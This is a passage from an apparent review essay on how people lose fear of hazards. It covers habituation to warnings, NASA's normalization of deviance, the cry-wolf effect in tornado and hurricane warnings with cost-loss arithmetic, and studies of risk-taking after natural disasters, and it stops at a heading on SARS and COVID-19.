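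Most of the students who stopped checking said that the machine had seemed to be moving normally and posed no threat. That was reasonable, because the software had made it turn back every time. But once a student had ignored the machine more than 11 times, the software sent it straight at them. Counting a similar trap with a truck, 24 of the 32 students had a virtual accident in the first session. Unlike the phone study, this experiment doesn't show whether the students stopped noticing the beeping or learned a rule about the machine that was true until the researchers changed it.

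A week later, the 24 students who had been hit checked during 70% of the machine's approaches, up from 38%. The eight who had avoided an accident went from 71% to 78%. Being hit may have made people more careful, but those 24 had the accident because they were unusually inattentive that day, so some would probably have done better the second time anyway. Half of the students had never worked on a building site, but there is some evidence from construction workers. In ASME's *Immersive Tech on the Alert*, Kim says that brain recordings show these workers giving less attention to familiar alarms that they can still hear.

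Fear, like attention, can fade. In *Escalating risk-taking is linked to emotional habituation*, Haj-Ali, Glickman and Sharot (2025) sent 160 people up a virtual skyscraper 15 times and let them walk as far as they liked along a plank sticking out from it. With each trip, people tended to report less anxiety beforehand and walk further. Those whose anxiety fell fastest also increased their distance fastest, while their initial anxiety made no detectable difference.

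This correlation may arise because calmer people dared to go further, or because going further without falling calmed them. Excitement faded along with anxiety, so some people may have gone further to get the thrill back. Everyone knew throughout that the real plank was a centimetre thick and lay on the floor, so beliefs about the risk of dying explain neither their fear nor why it faded.

### Relaxing with and without understanding

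Habituation is useful when people relax about the right things. Temple University (2017), describing the neuroscientist Brock Kirwan's research on warnings, notes that the brain has no reason to devote its full resources to everything. Someone who reacted to every passing truck as if it were the first would get no work done.

Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) explored this question in *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* by interviewing 19 North Koreans living in northeast China without legal papers. A mistake could be disastrous for them, because Chinese authorities who found them could send them back. A phone could reveal where they were and whom they knew, but they needed one to find work and reach their families. Many had begun with sweeping precautions, such as posting nothing and accepting no contacts.

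Nine of the 19 participants had lived in China for at least three years, and eight of those nine had clearly relaxed. Two relaxed because they had learned more, for example through training from aid groups, and had replaced some of their general avoidance with precautions against particular threats. Meng and colleagues call this *adaptive* habituation. The other six relaxed only because nothing had happened to them, which Meng and colleagues call *erosive* habituation. One participant described relaxing without gaining any new understanding: "I just got less scared as time went on."

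A year without harm is poor evidence of safety, because the harm can come long after the mistake. A phone company may store records of someone's calls for years before anyone looks at them. The interviews also have survivorship bias, since the researchers could only speak to people who had not been caught. If relaxed people get caught more often, many of them were missing from the sample.

The two kinds of relaxation can overlap. One person in the adaptive group said they felt safer partly because of deliberate study and partly because certain behaviour had got other people caught while their own had not. The study is based on single interviews with 19 people about how they had changed over the years, so it cannot establish how common either path is.

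The study also gives a reason not to treat lasting fear as the ideal. One participant avoided smartphones altogether, and learned only during the interview that an organisation helping North Koreans had been working in the same city. Many precautions also protected people less than they thought. Fourteen participants described turning off Wi-Fi to avoid being located and deleting their chats, but the mobile network could still locate them and companies could keep copies of the messages. With better knowledge, they would have feared some things less and others more.

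### How organisations move the line

An organisation can become less careful even while its staff pay close attention. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the best-known account of how this happens. It examines the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the booster rockets because the rubber O-rings meant to seal it had stiffened in the cold.

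By design, hot gas was never supposed to damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that it had eaten into one. They investigated, calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and noted that there was a backup ring behind it. NASA accepted the risk and kept flying. When similar damage appeared on later flights, it fell within what they had already accepted. When worse damage appeared, they analysed it and accepted that too. In 1985 gas burned through a main ring and damaged the backup, and NASA kept flying.

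Vaughan called this process the *normalization of deviance*. A group gradually comes to see as normal what it would once have treated as a warning. Vaughan argued that the engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules, though many people assumed after the accident that managers had knowingly broken them to keep to a schedule. They inspected the rings, wrote up the damage and reported it to their superiors, and each new decision went only slightly beyond the last.

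This differs from the habituation of the students with their phones. People at NASA were still looking at the rings, but the engineers had replaced the old standard with a new one and written down their reasons, so a more eye-catching report would not have restored the old one. New staff would have inherited the new standard without having felt the original alarm.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled them. One problem was that the discussion of temperature had concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had occurred in both warm and cool weather. The engineers had not used the undamaged flights, which were needed to show that cold was dangerous. When the presidential commission that investigated the accident included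 those flights, it found damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F (17°C) or colder, but on only 3 of the 20 warmer ones.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on that commission, criticized how NASA had interpreted its record. Officials had pointed out that gas had eroded only a third of the way through a ring and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the engineers did not understand what was happening in the joint. He also reported that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The 24 earlier flights could not support the managers' figure, because a record that short is compatible with a risk as high as 12% per flight. Two shuttles were eventually lost in 135 flights.

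The second shuttle loss followed a similar course. Insulating foam had broken off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In January 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia's wing, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry.

Both cases come from investigations of disasters, so they offer only limited support for a general rule. Every organisation that runs complicated machinery tolerates some known faults, and most of those faults never kill anyone. Teams that accept a small leak and turn out to be right are rarely written about. Testing whether accepting faults leads to accidents would require comparing organisations that later had accidents with others that did not.

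Peter Madsen, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley came closer to such a comparison in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016). They used records of American airlines from 1990 to 2007 to study how each airline's safety changed after different kinds of events. Airlines improved after their own accidents, after accidents at other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

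This fits Vaughan's account, in which people explain away damage that looks minor. It also fits the experiments in which a narrow escape made people more careful only if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. But the airlines that did not improve may have had less to learn, because an incident with no obvious danger may reveal less about what is wrong. An airline also tends to do better after an unusually bad year, whether or not it has learned anything. That tendency does not explain why airlines improved after other airlines' accidents, so that improvement is the stronger evidence of learning.

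### Dangers that have never occurred

None of these studies examined a danger that had never happened to anyone, so applying their findings to such a danger means extrapolating. The three processes lead to different expectations.

| Process | What sets it off | What to expect if the danger has never occurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Small samples | Relying on one's own experience | People who go by experience act as if the risk were zero, while people who go by published estimates may give it too much weight |
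| Risk habituation | Repeated exposure to the hazard or to warnings about it | Concern fades even if people's estimates stay the same, and partly returns after a break or when the warnings change |
| Normalization of deviance | Small faults that do no serious harm | Organisations accept larger and larger faults, each by comparison with the last |

People can make up for small samples of an ordinary danger by sharing what they have seen. If 100 people have each tried something 50 times, at least one will almost certainly have seen an outcome with a 1% chance. When a danger has never occurred, sharing experience only produces a larger sample with no cases. As with the 80 quiet years, people can use that sample to rule out high risks, but they learn little from it about small ones. To learn about small risks, they need a theory of how the disaster would happen, or evidence about the steps that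 would lead to it.

Small faults can provide evidence of a danger that has not yet caused a disaster. A damaged O-ring, for example, showed that part of the sequence leading to the loss of a shuttle could happen. An organisation facing a danger with no past cases may therefore get its best information from the minor events it is most likely to explain away. It can reduce the risk of dismissing them by writing down in advance what would count as a warning, then checking new faults against that original standard as well as the most recent one.

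People are right to become less afraid when something real has changed, such as their skill, or when they were too afraid to begin with and have since had a fair chance to find that out. *Effects of age and arm movement condition on dynamic balance performance* reports that people who balanced at a virtual height were less afraid of falling on their second attempt and also balanced better, so their lower fear matched a real improvement. The two North Koreans who had studied how phones expose people were similarly justified in being less afraid, at least of the threats they now understood.

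When people have gained no new skill or protection, how much a period without harm should reassure them depends on whether the harm would have appeared by now. Someone who has eaten at the same restaurant every week for a year without falling ill has good evidence that its kitchen is safe, because food poisoning usually appears within days. A builder who feels fine after five years of working with asbestos has learned almost nothing about the danger, because the cancers it causes usually take decades to develop.

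People can also lose their fear without dropping their precautions. An airline pilot with 10,000 hours in the air may feel no fear before take-off, and doesn't need to as long as the crew still works through the whole checklist. A survey that finds people less worried than they used to be is therefore weak evidence that they have become less careful. The reverse happened in the phone experiment, where the students were still worried about the forbidden permissions after many of them had stopped rejecting the apps.

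## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

The phone warnings that students learned to ignore were always accurate. Storm and flood warnings are often wrong, which gives people another reason to ignore the next one. The *cry-wolf effect*, named after Aesop's fable of the shepherd boy, is a drop in people's trust in warnings, or in their response to them, caused by earlier false alarms. Trust and response can change separately. For example, an office worker may stop trusting the fire alarm but still leave the building whenever it rings.

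Shlomo Breznitz, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, tested the idea in the laboratory and published the results in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He threatened volunteers with painful electric shocks, then cancelled the shocks. Each cancellation made the warnings less believable, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Barnes (2006), in *Public Perceptions of Flash Flood False Alarms*, repeats the objection that the laboratory had no neighbours or news media. Someone waiting for a shock can do little except feel afraid or not, whereas someone under a hurricane warning can look up the storm's track, call a cousin further down the coast, and decide whether the warning makes sense for their own house.

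### Two hurricanes that missed

In the summer of 1996, forecasts showed Hurricane Bertha and then Hurricane Fran heading for South Carolina. The governor ordered almost identical evacuations of the coast for each, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Less than two weeks after Fran, Kirstin Dow, Susan Cutter and their assistants interviewed 271 residents of Hilton Head and Myrtle Beach outside grocery and discount stores. *Crying Wolf* (1998) reports that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran.

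Despite the increase, the first false alarm may have discouraged some people from leaving for Fran. Fran was the stronger storm, and even more people might have left if Bertha had never threatened them. The residents' plans for the next hurricane are better evidence. About a third said they would leave, 48% said it would depend on factors such as the storm's strength and path, and 21% said they would stay. Only a few of those who planned to stay mentioned the earlier false alarms. More of them thought their homes were safe, and 81% of them had stayed for both Bertha and Fran, so the false alarms had probably not changed their minds.

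Dow describes a "significant reduction" in officials' credibility among the residents interviewed. Fewer than 2% of the undecided residents said an official order would be enough for them to decide. When asked for their most reliable source, 15% to 18% named the Weather Channel and only 6% to 8% named the governor's office. But nobody had asked these residents the same questions before Bertha, so they may have distrusted officials already.

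People seem similarly tolerant of false alarms about floods. Barnes analysed questionnaires from 419 people living on flood plains in Denver. Most (78%) wanted more warnings even if that meant more false alarms or close calls, and only 23% said that one or two of these would reduce their confidence in later warnings. The questions were about imagined warnings, and only about one in six people answered the questionnaire. Still, the results suggest that officials may worry too much about false alarms. In earlier work that Barnes cites, emergency managers said false alarms had not reduced their own confidence but would reduce the public's.

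### Tornado warnings and tornado deaths

South Carolina's residents had been through two false alarms in one season. People in tornado-prone areas go through many more, since about three in four American tornado warnings are false. The National Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in effect.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm rates, even after adjusting for other differences such as tornado strength. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

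Casualty records do not show who took shelter, though, so Simmons and Sutter had to infer that people responded less to warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways the analysis did not capture.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned 804 people between 2008 and 2010, each within weeks of one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings, and asked what they had actually done. Almost two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although in most of these areas more than half of the warnings had been false. When the analysis controlled for other factors, a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict the rate its residents perceived.

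But the actual rate did predict whether residents took protective action. For each 10-point rise in a county's false-alarm rate, the odds that a resident had done so were about 18% lower. People seemed to be reacting to false alarms that they had not noticed. They may have become used to sirens without keeping count, which would make habituation part of the explanation. Or something else about the counties may explain the pattern. With 17 events, there are at most 17 county rates to compare, no matter how many residents were surveyed.

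In another survey, published by Ripberger and colleagues in 2015, people who thought false alarms or missed tornadoes were more common trusted the National Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less inclined to respond to a future warning. This supports the cry-wolf effect, but respondents only said how they would react, and distrust may also lead people to remember more mistakes.

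Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the actual rate of false tornado alarms in people's counties did not predict whether they said they had taken action after a tornado alert. The data came from four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Respondents' estimates of the false alarm rate were unrelated to the actual rate. On average, they estimated 39%, when the actual figure was about 87%.

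This null result is weaker evidence than the size of the surveys suggests. Lim and colleagues calculated each county's false-alarm rate over five years, in which the average respondent's county received only about 13 tornado warnings. If the long-run rate were 87%, a rate calculated from 13 warnings would typically differ from it by about 9 points by chance. The rates in the study varied by only about 14 points, so much of the variation may have been noise, which would tend to hide a modest effect.

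Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have taken action, perhaps because people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and take shelter more often. A 2017 study by Jauernic and van den Broeke had found the opposite. Asked in the survey how a false alarm would affect them, 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% agreed that they would be more critical of future warnings. Relief and gratitude rose most when a warning proved false, while anger did not detectably change.

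### Why good warnings are usually false

A sensible warning policy may produce a high false-alarm rate, even though such a rate can look like incompetence. Suppose a precaution costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* if the event happens. If the chance of the event is *p*, the precaution saves *pL* on average, so it is worth taking whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. Forecasters call this the *cost-loss* rule.

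A shopkeeper who can spend $100 putting up shutters to prevent $10,000 of storm damage has a *C*/*L* of 1%, so the shutters are worth putting up even when the chance of a damaging storm is only 2%. Over 50 such warnings, the shutters cost $5,000 and, on average, prevent $10,000 of damage from one storm. The shopkeeper comes out $5,000 ahead, although 49 of the 50 warnings were false.

The same warning can also suit some people better than their neighbours. A family with a car and relatives inland can leave the coast easily, while someone who would lose a week's wages gives up much more. The family should leave at a lower level of risk, but both receive the same instruction from a siren or an evacuation order. Dow found that South Carolinians generally thought officials had handled the evacuations well, though some felt the advice did not suit their own circumstances.

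### Salting the roads

Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington ran an experiment in which they controlled the false alarms and the value of acting. They published it as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), and LeClerc's dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the full results.

Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost the company $1,000, and leaving them unsalted brought a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Salting was therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Each night, most students saw a temperature forecast and a computer's advice on whether to salt. Students who managed the money well enough won a few real dollars.

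The computer advised some students to salt whenever the chance of freezing reached 10%, and others only when it reached 20%, 30% or 40%. A higher threshold meant fewer false alarms but also more freezing nights without a warning. Half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of freezing. A control group saw only the temperature forecast. The analysis covered 354 students.

| Computer advised salting at | Share of warnings that were false | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust (1–6), advice only | Trust, with probability | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost, with probability |
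| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 2.6 | 2.9 | $1,042 | $997 |

The cry-wolf effect was small. Across both kinds of forecast, trust rose from 2.3 to 2.8 as the false-alarm rate fell from 68% to 53%. Students with the most false alarms made the worst decisions. They were also less likely to follow the advice than students in the two middle groups. This was partly good judgment, because on 11 nights the advice they received was to salt when it was not worth the money. Students with the fewest false alarms trusted the advice most but did not follow it more, perhaps because it had missed 11 freezing nights.

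LeClerc then compared two ways of improving the computer that gave the best advice, the one with the 20% threshold. Raising the threshold to 30% reduced false alarms from 64% to 60% of warnings, but made no detectable difference to trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. Keeping the threshold at 20% and adding the probability saved an average of $59 a night and made students more likely to follow the advice. With advice alone, students' choices matched the advice 1.11 times as often as the control group's choices happened to match it. This rose to 1.20 times when students also saw the probability.

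LeClerc concluded that the effect of stating a probability was "much stronger than the cry wolf effect". That is right for the comparison between these two remedies, but trust changed by about 0.4 points over the full range of false-alarm rates and by only about 0.25 points when a probability was added. The experiment also did not include a reliable source of warnings, since more than half of the warnings were false in every group.

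The improvement in decisions was modest, too. A student who ignored the forecasts and salted every night would have spent $1,000 a night, less than the average for students who had only the advice ($1,052) and about the same as the average for those who also saw the probability ($1,002). LeClerc left such students out of the analysis because they might only have been securing the cash prize. A student who used the 20% computer's advice perfectly would have spent $920 a night, so even the students with the most information missed more than half of the possible saving.

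Other experiments also suggest that people respond well to stated probabilities. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* used a game with the same cost-loss structure and found that giving people a probability did more to make them take precautions than simply telling them to. The instruction alone was more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because it conveyed false certainty. Combining a probability with a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the recommendation depended on the risk seemed to be a poor substitute for giving the numbers.

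In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023) separated the effects of false alarms from those of missed events. People in Britain played ten rounds of an online game, each representing a season that could bring normal or extreme weather. In each round they saw the forecast probability of an extreme season, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and said how many of their 500 points they would give up for full protection. For the first nine rounds, one group received accurate forecasts, another received forecasts prone to false alarms, and a third received forecasts prone to missing extreme seasons. About 57% of warnings were false in the false-alarm group, compared with 28% in the group with accurate forecasts.

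People who had seen more false alarms offered less for protection when they received a warning, but their offers in seasons without a warning did not change. Those who had seen more missed events offered more with or without a warning, as if they had decided to look after themselves. These effects were small compared with that of the stated probability. Even people who had repeatedly received exaggerated forecasts offered more when the forecast was 80% than when it was 60%.

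### Why the findings differ

Laboratory studies consistently find some cry-wolf effect, but field studies have mixed results. How burdensome a precaution is does not fully explain the differences. If people forgave false alarms more readily when the precaution was easy, the effect should be weaker for tornadoes than for hurricanes, because sheltering from a tornado usually takes minutes, while evacuating from a hurricane can mean losing days of work and spending hundreds of dollars. Yet the signs of a cry-wolf effect are stronger for tornadoes.

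How far ahead a warning comes may matter more. Coastal residents can watch a hurricane for days and see it turn away, so they can tell that the danger was real and why it missed them. Tornado warnings come an average of 13 minutes ahead. When nothing happens, officials don't tell people that the warning was false, or why. Some people may conclude that forecasters were careless, and others that the tornado passed just out of sight.

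People in Trainor and colleagues' survey defined "false alarm" in different ways. 41% described a reasonable warning of an event that did not develop as expected. Another 35% described a warning that nobody should have given, and some of them said forecasters had lied. About 7% thought of a siren test or a malfunction. The first group would probably call the South Carolina hurricanes close calls. A close call may even make the next warning more believable, much as a narrow escape made people more careful when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

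Trainor and colleagues did not find that people who saw false alarms as reasonable mistakes responded more to warnings. How people defined a false alarm did not predict what they had done. The case for explaining false alarms rests on other evidence, such as a study LeClerc cites in which people tolerated more false alarms if they could recognise the cause. In *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Mackie urges agencies to tell the public the reasons for false alarms, though an explanation can only restore confidence if the reason is a good one.

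Bad equipment was the reason for the false alarms in Carnation, a Washington State town of about 2,000 people downstream of a dam. On a dry morning in July 2020, a siren sounded and a loudspeaker announced that the dam had failed. A crew working on the warning system had set it off by accident. Nautilus reports that seven more false alarms followed over the next four years. Each time the siren sounded, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming.

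Leaving may still have been wise, even though the residents had good reason to lose trust in the siren. Suppose the dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any year and the siren gives two false alarms a year. Then only about 1 siren in 20,000 is real. But if staying during a real failure means certain death, someone with 40 years left to live loses about 18 hours of life on average by ignoring a siren, so driving uphill for an hour or two would still be worth it.

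A resident might do better still by checking first. People in Carnation thought they had up to an hour before the water arrived, so a five-minute call to the sheriff would do little harm if someone answered. Collienne Becker, who sat in traffic during the first alarm believing she would die, told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether a siren was real. Wiczorek and Meyer found similar behaviour in the laboratory, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification*. When the stakes were high, people whose alarm was prone to false alarms checked for themselves more often, even when it was silent. Checking is sensible when an alarm is unreliable and there is time, but it can use up most of a 13-minute tornado warning.

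The same false alarm can leave one person less willing to respond and another better prepared. The director of Carnation's senior centre said the first siren had taught staff how to evacuate. In January 2018 the authorities in Hawaii mistakenly sent an alert about an incoming ballistic missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. In a later survey, at least one person said they would never trust the agency that sent it again, while others said they would be readier to take precautions next time. An average across these people could show no effect of false alarms even though many of them had changed.

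### How much credibility is a warning worth?

The cost-loss rule treats each warning separately. If a false alarm makes people less likely to respond to a later warning, forecasters should account for that harm and may need to warn less often than the rule implies.

The shopkeeper's figures, now with *C* = 1 and *L* = 100, can also be applied to a town where 80% of people respond to warnings. In this example, one real event will come later, with a warning, before the town's trust recovers. Forecasters are deciding whether to warn today about a 2% risk. For each person who responds, the warning saves 2 on average and costs 1, a gain of 1, or 0.8 per person across the whole town.

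The warning has a 98% chance of being false. If a false alarm lowers the later response rate by *d*, the town loses an extra 100*d* per person in the later event, so the expected loss from today's warning is 0.98 × 100*d*, or 98*d*. The warning is worth giving only if 98*d* is less than 0.8, which requires that a false alarm lower the later response rate by less than about 0.8 percentage points.

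| Chance of the event today | Gain per resident from warning | Largest fall in later response that leaves the warning worthwhile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.8 | 0.8 points |
| 5% | 3.2 | 3.4 points |
| 10% | 7.2 | 8 points |
| 25% | 19.2 | 26 points |

A warning with a 2% chance of coming true is barely worth giving, so even a small loss of credibility can outweigh its benefit. At 10%, the loss would have to be ten times as large. Holding back warnings to protect credibility therefore makes sense mainly for those least likely to come true. On these figures, an average tornado warning, which has about a 25% chance of coming true, would be worth giving even if it greatly reduced trust.

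No study has measured how much a single false alarm reduces later response, but the telephone survey allows a rough guess. In a county where 9 of the last 12 tornado warnings were false, one more false alarm would raise the false alarm rate from 75% to 77%. If the relationship that Trainor and colleagues found is causal, the share of people taking action would fall from 80% to about 79.4%. That drop of 0.6 percentage points is close to the limit for a 2% warning and far below the limit for a 10% one. If Lim and colleagues are right that the actual false alarm rate has no effect, even the 2% warning stays within its limit.

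The limits on lost credibility also depend on what happens before trust recovers. They would be ten times higher if there were only a 1 in 10 chance of a real event in that time, and half as high if there were two real events. Some people's response may never recover, because Americans can turn off many emergency alerts on their phones. If a false alarm about a 2% risk led one resident in a hundred to turn off alerts, and those residents would otherwise have responded to the later warning, the false alarm would have done more harm than good.

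The calculation leaves out the harm that staying silent can do. If the 2% event happens without a warning, people may trust forecasters less, as Ripberger and colleagues found for missed tornadoes, and may start protecting themselves when there is no need, as the players in the online game did. Anyone who warns of a rare and severe danger, including researchers who warn about AI, has to weigh these harms against those of a false alarm.

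Forecasters who are unsure whether to warn could publish the probability and let people decide. This seems to reduce the cry-wolf effect, but it may work badly for small risks. In earlier versions of the road-salting experiment, it was worth salting whenever the chance of freezing was at least 17%. When the chance was between 17% and 23%, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. People can take a probability that small as a reason to do nothing, even when the possible loss is large enough to justify acting.

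## Does surviving one danger change how people judge a different one?

Someone who has stopped trusting a flood siren may still obey a tornado warning. Nearly all the studies so far examined how experiencing a hazard affects people's judgment of that same hazard, so they show little about how people will judge a new one. Only a few studies have tested whether the effects of surviving one danger carry over to another.

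Suppose a woman ignores a hurricane warning, her house survives, and years later she hears about a dangerous new virus. Her experience of the hurricane may have made her more willing to take risks of all kinds. She may have come to believe that she is lucky or tough, and that the virus won't harm her even if it kills her neighbours. Or she may have concluded that officials exaggerate, in which case she will doubt that the virus is dangerous to anyone.

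Each of these changes would leave different evidence. If a survivor has gained a taste for risk, it should affect even her bets on a coin toss, where she knows the odds and nobody has warned her. Researchers would need to ask how she thinks her chances compare with other people's to detect a belief in her own luck. Distrust of officials should affect how she responds to warnings but not how she bets on coins.

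### Childhood disasters and company debt

The two dangers differ most in a study of business leaders. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What doesn't kill you will only make you more risk-loving*, asked whether chief executives who grew up near natural disasters ran their companies differently. They traced the birthplaces of 1,508 American-born executives who led companies in the S&P 1500 share index between 1992 and 2012. For each executive, they looked up how many people natural disasters had killed in the home county, relative to its population, when the executive was between 5 and 15.

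The tenth of executives whose counties had the highest death rates formed the "extreme" group. Those whose counties had no such deaths formed the comparison group, and the rest formed the "medium" group.

| Compared with executives whose counties had no disaster deaths | Medium group | Extreme group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debt as a share of the company's assets | 3.3 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
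| Cash as a share of assets | 1.2 points lower | 2.2 points higher |
| Borrowing to cover each dollar of a funding gap | 5 cents more | 15 cents less |

These differences are large, since the average company's debt was about 25% of its assets. Companies run by the medium group also had lower credit ratings and went bankrupt more often. Bernile and colleagues suggest that people who live through a disaster without seeing its worst consequences become less sensitive to danger, while those who see many deaths become more careful. MacCurdy said much the same about Londoners in the Blitz.

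But many people in the medium group may have had no real experience of disaster. About two-thirds of the executives came from counties with at least one disaster death during those ten years, so the medium group includes more than half of the sample. In a county of a million people, one storm death was enough to put a child in this group, and the child might never have heard about it. Some of the executives had probably moved away from their home county before age 15.

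Errors of this kind usually hide an effect rather than create one. The pattern also disappeared when Bernile and colleagues assigned each executive a random home county. They controlled for the executive's state and year of birth, and for how deadly disasters in the home county were from 1900 to 2010, which makes it less likely that the results just reflect a bolder culture in places with many storms.

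The analysis compares each company with itself under different chief executives. But a board that wants to borrow more may look for a bold new leader, so the company might have taken on more debt whoever got the job. Bernile and colleagues examined a small number of cases in which the board did not control the timing of the change, and found that company policy still shifted in the expected direction. They accept that boards may choose executives partly for their attitude to risk. That would not explain why childhood disasters should predict this attitude.

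The sample could also be misleading in a way that these checks would not detect. Executives were about as likely as other Americans to have grown up near a fatal disaster, which suggests that disasters had little effect on how many children became executives, but they may have affected which children did. Suppose a moderate disaster makes some children bolder and others more timid, and companies mostly promote the bold ones. Executives who grew up near such disasters would then take more risks than other executives, even though the disasters had not made children bolder on average.

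No one asked the executives how lucky or tough they felt. Heavy borrowing could come from a taste for risk or from a belief that things will work out, and company accounts don't show which.

### Betting after a disaster

A simple bet with stated odds is a better way to measure someone's willingness to take risks. Cameron and Shah (2013), in *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, offered real money to about 1,550 people in 120 villages in East Java, Indonesia. Each person chose one of six bets, then guessed which hand held a blue marble. The safest bet paid about a day's wages whether the guess was right or wrong. The riskiest paid as much as four days' wages for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one.

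On average, 17% of people chose one of the two riskiest bets. People in villages that had suffered a flood or earthquake in the previous three years were 7 percentage points less likely to do so. The experience of disaster therefore seems to have affected people's choices in an unrelated bet involving marbles.

This may be because they expected another disaster, even if their taste for risk had not changed. A year later, people who had been through a flood put the chance of another one in the next year at 43% on average, compared with 12% among other people. The true figure was about 3%. Someone who expects to lose the harvest has good reason to keep a day's wages safe, whatever they feel about gambling. Cameron and Shah favour this explanation but cannot rule out a change in taste as well.

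Their explanation fits floods better than earthquakes. People who had been through an earthquake put the chance of another at 18%, barely above the 17% that others gave. But people who lived closer to the centres of recent earthquakes also made safer bets. If the earthquakes made them more cautious, something other than the expected chance of another one was probably involved.

In Japan, a study of a much larger earthquake found the opposite effect, at least among men. *Do Risk Preferences Change?* (Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe, 2015) used a national survey that happened to be carried out one or two months before the March 2011 earthquake and again with the same people about a year later. Both times, people said how much they would pay for an imaginary lottery ticket with a 50% chance of winning 100,000 yen (about $1,000). The final sample was 3,221 people.

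Before the earthquake, the typical man's answers implied that he would pay about 13,000 yen for a lottery ticket worth 50,000 yen on average. Afterwards, men in places where the shaking had been strong enough to make walking difficult became more willing to gamble. Going from moderate shaking to the strongest in the sample added about 3,000 yen to what a man would pay. Men in the worst-shaken places also became more likely to gamble at least once a week. The effect on men was still about as large five years later. Women showed no clear change.

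This is the best evidence that surviving a disaster can change a person's willingness to take risks, because the survey followed the same people and the odds on the lottery ticket stayed the same. It is weaker evidence that people come to feel lucky or tough. Men in the worst-shaken places reported more stress, depression and trouble sleeping, which seems unlike MacCurdy's "flavour of invulnerability". Hanaoka and colleagues suspect that these emotions made the men take more risks but could not test this directly, and nobody asked the men whether they expected to be luckier than other people.

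### Why Indonesia and Japan disagree

The studies may disagree partly because of when researchers questioned people. Cameron and Shah questioned people only after the disasters, so they had to assume that villagers in places with and without a recent disaster had been equally cautious beforehand. When Hanaoka and colleagues looked only at answers from after the earthquake, the effect on men disappeared. Cautious people in Japan already tended to live where the government predicted fewer severe earthquakes, and a comparison using only those later answers could not fully account for such differences.

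In Japan, this way of comparing people made the men in badly shaken places look more cautious than they had become. A similar error in Indonesia could have produced some of the caution that Cameron and Shah found. They argue that people in rural East Java mostly live where their families have always lived, and that the whole province is prone to floods and earthquakes. People in villages with and without a recent disaster were also similar in age, education and poverty. But only about a dozen of the 120 villages had reported a recent disaster, so a few unusually cautious ones could have had a large effect on the main comparison.

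The two studies also differed in their participants and stakes. Women were more often at home when Cameron and Shah's team visited, so they were overrepresented in the Indonesian sample. There are hints in the Japanese data that disasters make men bolder and women slightly more cautious. If so, the two results would conflict less than they seem to. The Indonesians were also playing for real money that many of them needed, while the Japanese were answering a question about an imaginary lottery.

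The severity of the disasters does not easily explain the difference. The pattern Bernile and colleagues found suggests that mild disasters make people bolder and deadly ones make them more careful. Nobody died in the floods and earthquakes that struck the Indonesian villages, yet people there became more careful. The Japanese earthquake and tsunami killed more than 15,800 people, but the survey included very few of the coastal communities where most of them died. The men who became bolder had mostly felt violent shaking without seeing the worst of the disaster, so they fit the pattern better than the Indonesians do.

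Neither study could include people who had died, and those who moved away could also distort the results. In Indonesia, about 5% of the sample left their villages over the next two years. If a disaster had driven away 5 people in every 100, all of them among the 17 who liked the riskiest bets, the share of risk-takers among those who stayed would fall from 17% to 12.6%. Even in this extreme case, the 4.4-point drop would not explain the whole 7-point difference. In Japan, the researchers compared each person's answer with their own earlier one, so people leaving could not make those who stayed look bolder. But the results may not apply to people who lost their homes and had to leave.

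### From SARS to COVID-19

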